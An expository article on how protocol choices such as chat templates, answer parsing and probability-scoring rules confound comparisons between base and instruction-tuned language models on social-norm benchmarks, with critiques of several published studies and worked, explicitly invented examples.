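# Confounds in Comparing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models on Tests of Social Norms

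## What is compared, and how a score difference can mislead

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can use them to write. Developers build current models in two phases. The first produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The second, post-training, turns the base model into a chat model, an assistant that answers questions and follows requests. Researchers also call this an instruction-tuned or aligned model. Because post-training is partly meant to make models behave acceptably, researchers have asked how it affects a model's grasp of social norms, the shared expectations about what is polite, fair or wrong. The obvious method is to give a base model and its chat version the same norm test and subtract one score from the other.

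The difference between a base model's score and an instruction-tuned model's score is hard to interpret because each score depends on the protocol as well as the model. The protocol is the whole procedure that produces the score, including the wording of the prompt, the answer format, the rule that turns output into a choice, and the treatment of replies that contain no choice. Post-training can change how a model responds to the protocol as well as how well it tells acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and the score difference does not separate these effects.

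### From base model to chat model

Developers train a base model only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, over an enormous amount of text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the earlier ones, and training adjusts the network to make real texts as probable as possible. The task is the same for questions as for other text, so after a question a base model may produce an answer, a second question, or the rest of a forum post.

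Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the relative size of the training stages, because its developers released the data and intermediate versions for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected material such as mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage of training on long documents. The developers deliberately included some instruction data in the midtraining. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, while post-training took about nine days.

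Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good replies to example requests. Preference optimisation follows, in which people or other models compare two replies to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a separate reward model, which learns to predict these comparisons and then provides the training signal. Direct preference optimisation trains on the comparisons themselves, without reinforcement learning (Zeng and Mai, 2026, *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter conversational version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.2 million examples in the supervised stage and about 260,000 pairs in the preference stage, followed by a round of reinforcement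 learning. Some of those examples teach the model to call software functions. A comparison of base and chat models therefore measures the effect of all of this training, only part of which is meant to teach acceptable conduct.

Developers also train a chat model on input in a fixed layout, called a chat template, which wraps each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking and where a turn ends. *Chat templates*, a page in Hugging Face's software library documentation, explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different markers, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. If the prompt lacks the final marker, which opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

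Neither prompt format is neutral, because the chat template is strange input for a base model and plain text departs from what the chat model's developers trained it on. Using the template can also change other parts of the prompt. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, turning on the template in that benchmark-running program also removes the space that the program otherwise puts before the answer.

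### From probabilities to an answer

At every step a language model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of this probability, the log-probability, because adding logarithms is easier than multiplying many small probabilities. The log-probability is zero for a token with probability 1 and more negative the less likely the token is. To generate text, software picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same reply each time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so replies vary from run to run.

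To find out which answer a model gives, a tester can either compare the probabilities of the permitted answers, using one of several scoring rules, or let the model write and look for a choice in the text. Suppose a base model is given a story and asked whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. In this invented example, it gives "no" a probability of 9%, "yes" 4% and a line break 30%. Comparing the two answers yields "no", while greedy decoding yields a line break and whatever comes after it.

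Base models can put little probability on the permitted answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions for one-word judgments and measured the total probability they gave the two permitted words. When judging whether negated statements were true, such as that a certain Indian city is not in China, one base model in Google's Gemma 3 family gave those words 18% and another gave them 25%, with the rest going to text that no answer key covers.

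### What the norm benchmarks ask

A norm benchmark is a fixed set of questions about what people consider acceptable, expected or wrong, with human judgments as the answer key. The best known is probably ETHICS. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) divides its more than 130,000 examples into five parts. In the justice part, a model judges whether a reason for unequal treatment or a claim about what someone deserves is reasonable. In the virtue part, it judges whether a character trait fits a scene, and in the deontology part, whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable. In the utilitarianism part, it judges which of two events is more pleasant, and in the commonsense morality part, whether a narrator clearly should not have acted as described.

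*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning, along with crowd workers' judgments of how good or bad the action is and how many people would agree. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) contains 12,000 seven-sentence narratives. In each, a character reaches the same goal once by keeping a norm and once by breaking it, and the model has to tell the moral action from the immoral one.

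Social IQa is a borderline member of the group, since its three-option questions are more about why people act, how others will feel and what happens next than about what is right. Human test-takers scored 84% on it in *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019). NormAd has about 2,600 scenes of etiquette from 75 countries, and the model labels whether the behaviour in each is acceptable (yes, no or neutral). To vary how much help the model gets, *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) provides the rule itself, the country with an abstract value, or the country alone.

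ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social IQa were first tested by fine-tuning a network on the training questions and reading its judgment from an output built for the purpose, so the choice of protocol hardly arose. Testers now put the same questions to general-purpose models in words, and each tester has to design the rest of the procedure. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked for four reasoning steps and a verdict in a structured format. On Moral Stories, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, Llama-3.3-70B 74.8% and Qwen2.5-72B 49.9%, about what guessing between two actions would give.

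### Knowing a norm and reporting it

A model may score at the level of guessing because it contains nothing that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, or because it contains that information but does not produce it in the form the test requires. "Knowing" here means only that a researcher can recover the distinction from the model's probabilities or internal states, and "reporting" means that the distinction reaches the scored answer.

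In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested models' knowledge of language both by prompting for judgments about sentences and by measuring the probabilities the models assigned to the text itself. Models of that time did worse when prompted for judgments. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on such prompts is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

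Laubrock also examined the models with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to predict the right answer from a model's internal activations. On negated statements, the probes scored at or near the maximum at telling true from false in every model. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, but post-training corrected this. The probes also did well at detecting whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but there post-training made the answers worse on average. Someone who saw only the answers would have concluded that post-training added knowledge in the first case and removed it in the second.

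This evidence is limited, partly because neither task is a norm test. For the German texts, plain word frequencies separated the classes as well as the probes did, so a probe's success shows little more than that the information is available in the model. In all four models that Laubrock traced, the internal representation of the statement contributed to the repair for negated statements, strongly in one model, so the repair did not happen only at the last step before the answer. The distinction between knowing and reporting is useful for interpreting scores, but it does not correspond to a clean boundary inside the network.

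Reporting also matters, because users of an assistant get the answer it writes. A developer who wants to know how the assistant will behave should score that answer. But an improvement in reporting does not show that the model knows more.

### Confounds and shared flaws

A confound is a factor that varies along with the factor being studied and also affects the outcome. If a tester lets the chat model reply freely in its chat template but scores the base model by its probabilities on plain text, both post-training and the test protocol differ between the models. The tester then cannot tell how much each contributes to the difference in scores.

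Many objections to norm benchmarks concern what the tests measure rather than the comparison between base and instruction-tuned models. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024) argues that ETHICS does not measure the moral theories its parts are named after. The deontology questions test whether a model can apply certain rules, but rule utilitarians also have rules. The theories differ in how the rules are selected, which the questions don't test. The utilitarianism questions are about pleasantness, but only hedonists hold that well-being consists entirely of pleasantness. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained philosophers, also relabelled 100 random items from each of the three theory-based parts. They disagreed with the given label in 19% of the utilitarianism pairs and found that 18% of the deontology items required only knowledge of what is physically impossible,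 not ethics.

Even if the objection is right on every count, it does not explain why one model scores higher, because the base and chat models face the same questions and labels. It does affect how to interpret the higher score, which might, for example, measure agreement with crowd workers' everyday judgments rather than the deontology the benchmark was meant to test. Wrong labels also affect the size of the difference. If 19% of the labels on a two-way choice are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to which items a model gets right, every true difference keeps its sign but shrinks to 62% of its size (one minus twice the error rate), so a ten-point difference shows up as about six points.

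A shared flaw can still become a confound. Zeng and Mai converted ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101 into fine-tuning data and kept the original judgments. A chat model post-trained on such data may learn the labels, including the wrong ones. Reproducing those errors would then raise its score but not the base model's.

### Splitting a score difference

Write S(m, x) for the score of model m under protocol x, with g for generated answers and p for probabilities. A study that scores the chat model by what it writes and the base model by probabilities reports the left side of this identity:

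S(chat, g) − S(base, p) = [S(chat, p) − S(base, p)] + [S(chat, g) − S(chat, p)]

The first bracket is a training effect, the difference between two models' scores under the same protocol. The second is a measurement effect, the difference between one model's scores under two protocols. The identity is simple algebra and holds for any scores. It shows that the reported figure is the sum of the two effects, and a study with only two scores cannot separate them.

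The following numbers are invented. They give percentages of correct answers on some norm benchmark.

| | Generated answers (g) | Probabilities (p) | g minus p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52 | 78 | −26 |
| Chat model | 83 | 76 | +7 |
| Chat minus base | +31 | −2 | |

Researchers could report four different results for these same two models, depending on whether they score each model by its written answers or by its probabilities. The chat model scores 31 points higher than the base model when both are scored by written answers, and 2 points lower when both are scored by probabilities. If the chat model is scored by written answers and the base model by probabilities, the difference is +5, the sum of the identity's two terms, −2 and +7. If the chat model is scored by probabilities and the base model by written answers, the difference is +24.

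It is right to discard the two mixed pairings, but the remaining two, which each use a single protocol for both models, give differences of +31 and −2 points. Using the same protocol removes the measurement effect from the comparison only if that effect is equal for both models, and here it is −26 points for one and +7 for the other. These effects differ by 33 points, and the two same-protocol results necessarily differ by the same amount. Statisticians call this difference an interaction.

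The base model would score 52% if it wrote a readable choice for only two thirds of the questions, got 78% of those right, and had all its other replies counted as wrong. Most of the 31 points would then come from the chat model giving an answer when asked for one. The chat model's own seven points might come from the reasons it writes before its verdict. An effect of that size is realistic. In an experiment with six OpenAI chat models, Huang and colleagues found a mean accuracy on moral scenarios of 53.8% with free-form replies and 60.8% with the stepwise format.

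Laubrock's results on German texts give a real example of the identity. They use a measure of sensitivity on which zero is chance and negative values mean that the model ranks the texts in the wrong order. On textbook summaries, the base version of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, scored −0.12 with a plain prompt. The post-trained version scored −0.44 with the same prompt and −0.16 with its chat template. The training effect is therefore −0.32 and the measurement effect is +0.28. A study that used the plain prompt for the base model and the chat template for the post-trained model would have found a change of only −0.04.

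Laubrock labels only the same-prompt comparisons "clean", and 14 of the 18 showed a decline after post-training. With two other versions of the prompt, one paraphrased and one with the question before the text, the average decline remained, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline under all three versions. When both models are tested under the same protocol, a difference in their scores is an effect of training under that protocol. Whether it holds under another protocol has to be tested. To test this for generated answers and probabilities, a tester needs all four scores, one for each model under each method.

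## Published comparisons of base and chat models on norm tests

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* that a chat model did 38.6% better than its base model on a norm benchmark, and they attribute the difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They had one score for each model, so the difference could come from training, measurement or both. Other researchers, using different scoring methods, have found little effect or effects in opposite directions.

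### A 38.6% gain on school questions

Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, Social, has 12,383 multiple-choice questions from IXL, an online education platform that follows the American school curriculum. In one question, pupils choose which of four sentences is an example of a law, and the right answer is that you must stop at a red light. About 81% of the questions belong to language arts, where pupils tell facts from opinions but also pick the word that does not rhyme or match capital and lowercase letters. Yuan and colleagues include the language arts questions because they regard communication skills as fundamental to social norms. Their averages give the two subjects equal weight, so the 2,315 social studies questions count for as much as the 10,068 language arts questions.

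The tested models were LLaMA2-70B-Chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both from 2023, and three sizes of UnifiedQA, an older and much smaller question-answering model. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Average | Social studies | Language arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 38.4 | 32.2 | 44.7 |
| UnifiedQA-Small | 44.2 | 36.2 | 52.2 |
| LLaMA2-70B (inferred) | 45.6 | | |
| UnifiedQA-Base | 54.5 | 49.0 | 60.0 |
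| UnifiedQA-Large | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.4 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 84.2 | 90.4 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 89.4 | 91.9 | 86.9 |

The base model's score is an inference from the 38.6% gain. Yuan and colleagues' other gains are differences in percentage points. For example, they put GPT-3.5-Turbo 24.4% above UnifiedQA-Large in social studies, which is 91.9 minus 67.5. If the 38.6% gain is also a difference in percentage points, LLaMA2-70B scored 84.2 minus 38.6, or 45.6%. If it is a relative gain, unlike the others, the model scored about 61%.

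The base LLaMA2-70B's score of 45.6% is seven points above guessing and nine below UnifiedQA-Base, on a test with questions as simple as which month comes before February. It would be a strange measure of what the model knew. If the model lacked this material, post-training must have taught it much of a primary-school curriculum, which seems unlikely given that post-training uses examples of good replies and comparisons between replies. More likely, the base model had much of the knowledge but did not produce it in a form that the scoring procedure could use.

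The procedure makes this plausible. The models wrote their replies without seeing any solved examples. Yuan and colleagues then searched each reply for the phrase "answer is" and tried to match what followed to one of the options. If that failed, they chose the option with the smallest Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another.

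This fallback assigns an answer to almost any text, but that may not be the model's own answer. Suppose it compares a 400-character reply with options of 20 and 60 characters. Turning the reply into the short option takes at least 380 deletions, and turning it into the long one takes at least 340. A long reply therefore tends to match the longest option, regardless of content. This has little effect on a chat model that states its answer and stops, but a base model that goes on to write three more quiz questions may get a score unrelated to its ability.

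Some arithmetic shows how little the accuracy figure settles. Assume that a fraction *f* of the base model's replies contain a readable choice, that a proportion *a* of those choices are right, and that the fallback does no better than guessing on the rest:

score = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × 38.4%

If every reply is readable, a score of 45.6% means that the base model answers 45.6% of the questions correctly and has learned very little about social norms. But suppose it is as accurate as the chat model whenever its reply is readable, so that *a* is 84.2%. Then *f* is (45.6 − 38.4) / (84.2 − 38.4), or about 0.16, so a base model that had learned as much as the chat model but gave a readable answer to only about one question in six would get the same score. Any case between these two is also possible. Distinguishing among them requires knowing how often the fallback was used, or scoring the options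 by their probabilities.

It is also unclear what prompt the base model, LLaMA2-70B, received. Yuan and colleagues describe the prompt they gave to GPT-3.5-Turbo and explain that LLaMA2-Chat had the same zero-shot setting, but they do not describe the set-up for the base model. If LLaMA2-70B received the same instruction, it had no solved example whose pattern it could continue, and if it received a different one, the comparison varied both the prompt and the model.

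Yuan and colleagues also checked calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They measured confidence by summing the log-probabilities of the tokens in the predicted answer. The chat model was well calibrated and the base model was not, which they take as a sign that alignment training is important. But bad parsing would produce the same result. If the extracted choice has little to do with the reply, the reply's probability cannot predict whether the choice is right. The sum also becomes more negative with every extra token, so a rambling reply gets a low confidence score regardless of its content. Ignorance could also cause poor calibration, so this test does not distinguish between the two explanations either.

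Even if training produced the whole gain, that would not show that RLHF was responsible. Yuan and colleagues call RLHF the only notable difference between the two models, but in their appendix they describe the base model as lacking instruction tuning. Learning from example replies may have produced much of the gain, especially if the base model's problem was with format.

They also interpret recent models' greater improvement in social studies than in language arts as a sign of RLHF. LLaMA2-70B-Chat beats UnifiedQA-Large by 22.9 points in social studies and 10.6 in language arts. But UnifiedQA is not the base model of LLaMA2-Chat, and the two differ in size and in nearly everything about their training. Testing the claim would require comparing LLaMA2-70B-Chat with its base model, LLaMA2-70B, in each subject.

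Another of their experiments is consistent with the idea that these scores depend on eliciting what a model already knows. They gave LLaMA2-70B-Chat a Wikipedia search, a calculator and a prompt to reason step by step. With all three, it scored 91.8% in social studies. Removing the reasoning lowered the score by 1.5 points, while removing the search lowered it by 0.2 and removing the calculator by 0.4. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned certain fundamentals and needed better prompting. The differences are small, and the experiment involved only the chat model, but the same argument applies more strongly to a base model.

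### Adding preference training to models that already follow instructions

Rao and colleagues, who made the etiquette benchmark NormAd, compared versions of LLaMA-1, a model family from 2023, that had only supervised fine-tuning with versions that also had preference training. Leaving out base models avoided much of the format problem. All the models they compared had been trained to answer requests, so a difference between them is less likely to come from one model's failure to answer at all.

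The preference-trained versions used direct preference optimisation, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or KTO. PPO is a reinforcement learning method, used here in a form that learns from a fixed set of replies. KTO learns from single replies marked as good or bad instead of from comparisons. Direct preference optimisation and KTO were only marginally better than PPO at 7 billion parameters, but the gains were much larger at 30 billion, where KTO performed best. The result was strongest when the model was given the relevant rule of etiquette, though the trends were similar when it was given only the country, or the country and an abstract value.

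When the prompt states the rule, the model can judge whether the behaviour in the scene complies without already knowing the custom. Rao and colleagues compare this task to an ordinary test of whether one text follows from another. The gain at 30 billion parameters therefore need not mean that preference training taught the model any etiquette.

The "neutral" label allows another explanation. Rao and colleagues generated equal numbers of scenes that follow a norm, break it or are irrelevant to it, so a model that never answers "neutral" can score at most about two thirds. Their five best models, including the 30-billion-parameter KTO model, averaged only 42% on neutral scenes even when given the rule, while human annotators scored 98%. If KTO made the model more likely to answer "neutral", accuracy could rise a good deal without the model getting any better at telling polite behaviour from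 rude. Separate scores for the three labels, before and after preference training, would show whether this happened.

Better preference training helped more with scenes from English-speaking and European countries than with scenes from the African-Islamic group, so the size of the training effect depends partly on which countries a benchmark covers.

### Model families that move in opposite directions

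Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked models questions with no official right answer. Each question describes a scene in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference, and the model chooses which to follow. For instance, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. They built 318,720 such questions from NormAd and a second cultural dataset, varying the countries, ages and genders of the two people in each scene and which of them held the preference.

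Post-training had opposite effects in different model families. The chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B allowed the preference more often than their base versions did, considerably so for Llama and slightly for Qwen. The chat versions of DeepSeek-7B and especially Mistral-7B were more likely than their base versions to follow the custom. Qwen3 is a 2025 model, and the other three are older.

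Neither direction is an improvement in itself. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in five countries about some of the scenes, and people agreed least about scenes set in their own country. The result is therefore compatible with a gain in accuracy such as the one Yuan and colleagues report, but it is evidence against the idea that post-training pushes every model towards following norms.

Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' descriptions of their models. Meta writes that it trained Llama's chat version on human preferences for helpfulness and safety, which might encourage the model to respect what a person wants. Mistral presents its chat model mainly as a demonstration of fine-tuning. Borah and colleagues call this analysis correlational, and with so few model families, many explanations could fit the pattern.

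Option bias could explain some of the difference between base and chat models. The two options appeared in random order, so a base model that always chose the first one would allow the preference about half the time. If post-training then led the model to respond to the options' content, its rate would move away from 50%, which would look like a change in values. Mistral's chat version allowed the preference in fewer than 1% of its valid responses, so option bias in the base version could explain part of its large shift.

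Llama's shift could not be explained this way, because its base version was already far from an even split. The chat version allowed the preference in about a third of valid responses, and the base version allowed it less often. The chat version was also more permissive when the other person in the scene shared the preference, as one would expect from a model that responds to the details.

Counting only valid responses creates a different problem. If a base model gives valid responses to only some of the scenes, its rate is calculated from those scenes, while the chat model's rate is calculated from nearly all of them. The rates could then differ even if both models made the same choice in every scene they both answered.

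The chat models' results can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the main task, the chat version of OLMo 2 allowed the preference in 2–3% of valid responses. On 63 scenes with the survey wording shown to human participants, it chose the preference far more often than they did. An added instruction to balance customs and preferences raised DeepSeek's rate from 16.0% to 23.8% but changed the other models' rates by only about one percentage point. A training effect seen with one wording may be smaller or reversed with another.

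### Scoring statements instead of replies

A researcher can avoid unreadable replies altogether by not asking for any. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, measured how probable models found contrasting statements such as "In Japan, getting a divorce is ethical" and "In Japan, getting a divorce is unethical". The score is a difference of log-probabilities:

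Δ = log *p*(moral statement) − log *p*(non-moral statement)

The two statements are identical up to the last word or phrase, so the probability of the shared part cancels out, leaving only how much more strongly the model expects "ethical" than "unethical" after that beginning. Mohammadi and colleagues averaged over five pairs of terms, then correlated the results with average attitudes in two international surveys, the World Values Survey and a 2013 Pew Research Center survey. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's scores rise and fall exactly in line with public opinion, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relation.

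This format suits base models, which were trained to continue text. A uniform bias toward the word "ethical" doesn't affect the result, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. For the same reason, a model that rates everything as much too acceptable can still get a high correlation. The test concerns what people in a country believe, and a model might predict those beliefs accurately while giving quite different judgments of its own.

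Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that larger and instruction-tuned models often match the surveys better. The instruction-tuned Falcon-40B fits this conclusion, with correlations of 0.39 with the World Values Survey and 0.67 with Pew, as does an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters (0.44 and 0.57). But Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had correlations of 0.04 and −0.04, lower than those of the smallest GPT-2, a base model from 2019 with 117 million parameters (0.21 and 0.16). Bare statements are unusual input for a chat model, which might have lowered Llama 3.3's correlations.

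These comparisons don't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the models also differ in size and pretraining. The closest match is Bloom and its instruction-tuned relative BloomZ, but the Bloom model had 176 billion parameters and the BloomZ model had 560 million. The two also can't be compared on the same survey, because Bloom has a correlation only for the World Values Survey and BloomZ only for Pew.

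Mohammadi and colleagues scored OpenAI's chat models differently. OpenAI's interface did not provide the necessary probabilities, so they asked these models to rate each behaviour from −1 to +1. GPT-4o's ratings reached correlations of 0.50 and 0.62, which are among the highest in the study and feature prominently in its conclusions about instruction tuning. They acknowledge that scores based on written answers, like GPT-4o's, are not directly comparable with scores based on probabilities, like GPT-2's.

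### When the scoring method has to change

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, met the same obstacle with Social IQa, the benchmark about people's motives and reactions. They began with GPT-3, a base model from 2020, and used whole-answer scoring. For each of 1,954 questions they took the option *a* with the highest probability given the context, the question and up to 35 solved examples:

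chosen answer = the *a* that maximises *p*(*a* | context, question, examples)

The largest GPT-3 model scored 55%, compared with 33% for guessing. Sap and colleagues note that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with post-training, gave similar results. This comparison holds the scoring rule constant and, in contrast to the 38.6-point gain, suggests that post-training did little to help the model pick out the right answer. The evidence is thin because it comes from a footnote without figures and concerns early models and a borderline test of norms.

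A later appendix lists five OpenAI models for the same test. Testers could score each answer separately with GPT-3 and two post-trained successors, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They could not do this with the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so they had to show these models all three options and ask them to choose one.

Showing a model all the answer options changes the task. In one question, Aubrey babysits Tracey's children to earn money, and the model must choose what Tracey will want to do next. GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation" over letting Aubrey know that she is appreciated. Under whole-answer scoring, the model scores each answer without seeing the others. When it sees all the options, it can compare them and may detect that the vacation fits Aubrey better than Tracey. If GPT-4 beats GPT-3 when only GPT-4 sees the options together, newer pretraining, post-training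 and access to the alternatives may all have contributed.

Testers can partly check how much the scoring method matters by scoring the three older models both ways. If the method changes all three models' scores by about the same amount, it is reasonable to guess that it would change GPT-4's score by a similar amount. If the effect varies with post-training, as in the invented example where it was −26 and +7 points, the older models are a poor basis for predicting the effect on newer ones.

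### What released pairs can and cannot show

A released base model and its chat version are better matched than the models in most of these comparisons. LLaMA2-70B and LLaMA2-70B-Chat share their size, architecture and pretraining, unlike LLaMA2-Chat and UnifiedQA, or GPT-3 and GPT-4. If both models in such a pair give readable answers under the same protocol, a difference in their scores shows how that developer's post-training changed performance on that test. Someone choosing between the two models for a particular use may need to know only that.

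A single well-measured pair can also refute a general claim. Llama became less attached to custom after post-training, so post-training does not always make models more attached to it. Supporting a general claim is harder. If each family's direction were a coin toss, four families would all move the same way one time in eight, so even unanimity among the four that Borah and colleagues describe would have been weak evidence.

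Comparing a base model with its chat version can't show which stage of post-training changed the score, because the two scores would be the same whichever stage caused the change. Rao and colleagues could draw some conclusions about preference training because they had models from before and after that stage. Researchers could use the intermediate versions of Olmo 3 to ask the same norm questions after every stage and see where the scores change.

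## Scoring the same model by probability and by what it writes

Even with a well-matched pair such as LLaMA2-70B and LLaMA2-70B-Chat, a tester has to choose a rule for turning the models' output into answers. That choice can change one model's score by tens of points, and it often changes the base and chat models' scores by different amounts. Most measurements of this effect come from tests of knowledge and common sense. Of these, Social IQa, which covers people's motives and reactions, is the closest to a test of social norms.

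### The scoring rules

Write *q* for a question and *a* for one of the answer options, made up of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. Option-letter scoring lists all the options in the prompt under letters and compares how probable each letter is as the next token:

letter score = P(letter of *a* | *q*, all options)

Whole-answer scoring usually leaves the list out. The tester appends each option to the question in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

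log P(*a* | *q*) = log P(*t*₁ | *q*) + log P(*t*₂ | *q*, *t*₁) + … + log P(*t*ₙ | *q*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

Every extra token tends to lower this sum, so long options are at a disadvantage. A common remedy is to divide by length, in tokens or in characters:

length-normalised score = log P(*a* | *q*) / *n*

Another remedy corrects for the fact that some phrases are improbable in any context. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, measured how much more probable an answer becomes when the question precedes it. They compared its probability after the question with its probability after *d*, a short stock phrase such as "the answer is:":

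corrected score = log P(*a* | *q*) − log P(*a* | *d*)

They call this domain conditional PMI, short for pointwise mutual information.

An invented item shows how the rules can disagree. Leo borrows a friend's bicycle and scratches it, and the question is what he should do next. The options are (A) "Nothing", (B) "Put it back and hope that his friend does not notice" and (C) "Own up", which is the right answer. Assume that every word is one token and that a model gives these values, with natural logarithms:

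| | A. Nothing | B. Put it back… | C. Own up | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the letter | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.27 | C |
| log P(*a* given *q*) | −3.9 | −16.5 | −7.0 | A |
| The same per token | −3.9 | −1.5 | −3.5 | B |
| The same per character | −0.56 | −0.32 | −1.17 | B |
| log P(*a* given *d*) | −3.5 | −19.5 | −12.0 | |
| Corrected score | −0.4 | +3.0 | +5.0 | C |

Option A wins on the raw sum because it is a single common word. Option B wins after division by length because most of its words are easy to predict once the sentence has begun. "Own up" is an unusual phrase, but the question makes it about 150 times more probable (e⁵), so it wins when the score is corrected for how probable each phrase is without the question. The model's probabilities for the three phrases don't change between scoring rules, so whether it is judged to "know" the norm depends on the rule.

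Answer length could bias scores on norm benchmarks. If the considerate option is usually longer, as in "tell the owner and offer to pay for the repair", the raw sum of token log-probabilities will make a model look less considerate than it is. Dividing that sum by length could make the model look more considerate than it is.

Adjusting for answer length can change the result even on yes-or-no questions. The invented model from earlier gave "no" a probability of 9% and "yes" 4%. Dividing the log-probabilities by the number of characters gives −1.20 for "no" and −1.07 for "yes", so "yes" scores higher although it is less than half as probable. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out this side effect of "yes" having one more letter than "no" in *OLMES*, a standard for testing base models on multiple-choice questions. OLMES uses the raw probabilities when the options are yes and no.

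### Competition between different wordings

Holtzman and colleagues' correction is meant to solve a problem they call surface form competition. A model spreads its probability over every possible string, including many that mean the same thing, but the test lists only one wording of each answer. In their example, someone wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, leaving "whirlpool bath" with less than "puddle".

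Norm questions are prone to the same problem, because there are many ways to say that Leo should tell his friend. In the invented item, the three listed options together receive only about 2% of the probability. The rest could include "tell his friend", "apologise" and "be honest about it", none of which counts towards option C.

Holtzman and colleagues applied all three scoring rules to the largest GPT-3 model, a base model from 2020. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 61.0% with the raw sum, 57.4% after division by length and 66.7% with the correction. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the same rules gave 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5%, so the best rule on each test was the worst on the other.

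Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between wordings could change an answer. Let *M* be the total probability of the listed options. The strings outside the list share 1 − *M*, and in the worst case all of them are paraphrases of the runner-up. Competition therefore cannot have changed the model's choice if

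1 − *M* < P(top option) − P(runner-up)

If a model gives "whirlpool bath" 55% and "puddle" 35%, only 10% is left over. Adding all of it to "puddle" would bring that option to 45%, still below 55%. For the scratched bicycle, about 98% is left over and the top two options are about 2 percentage points apart, so competition could easily have decided the answer.

Listing the options in the prompt raises *M*, since the prompt then shows which wordings are allowed. With the options listed and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers on each of three datasets. But Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options could make base models less accurate, even as the options' total probability rose. The drop was substantial for OPT 30B and the smaller of their two GPT-3 base models. The correction helped when the prompt didn't list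 the options, and generally lowered accuracy for models that benefit from having them listed.

These models date from 2020 to 2022, and the exact effects may not carry over to newer ones, but the pattern still matters for comparing base and chat models. Listing the options for both may help the chat model and hurt the base model, while applying the correction to both may do the reverse. The correction is also biased against any answer that is probable whatever the question, and "it is rude" might be such an answer on an etiquette test. Post-training can change how probable that phrase is after "the answer is:" as well as after the question, so the size of the penalty can differ between the two models.

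### Letters or whole answers

To answer with a letter, a model has to recognise the list, compare the options, keep track of which letter belongs to which option and produce the letter alone. Whole-answer scoring needs only the ability to continue text. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models both ways on ten benchmarks, with five solved examples in every prompt. For Social IQa, they used 1,000 questions with three options each and divided the whole-answer log-probabilities by the number of characters. Some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

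| Base model | Letter | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.7B | 33.5 | 51.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 35.1 | 56.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 33.9 | 60.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 58.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama2-13B | 65.9 | 63.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.3 | 63.0 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 76.1 | 54.9 |
| Llama3-70B | 78.9 | 65.6 |

Eight of the 15 models scored between 32.8% and 35.1% when scored by letter, about what guessing would give, and between 46.4% and 60.1% by whole answer. From the letter scores alone, Falcon-7B would seem to have learned nothing about how people behave. Most of the stronger models scored higher by letter.

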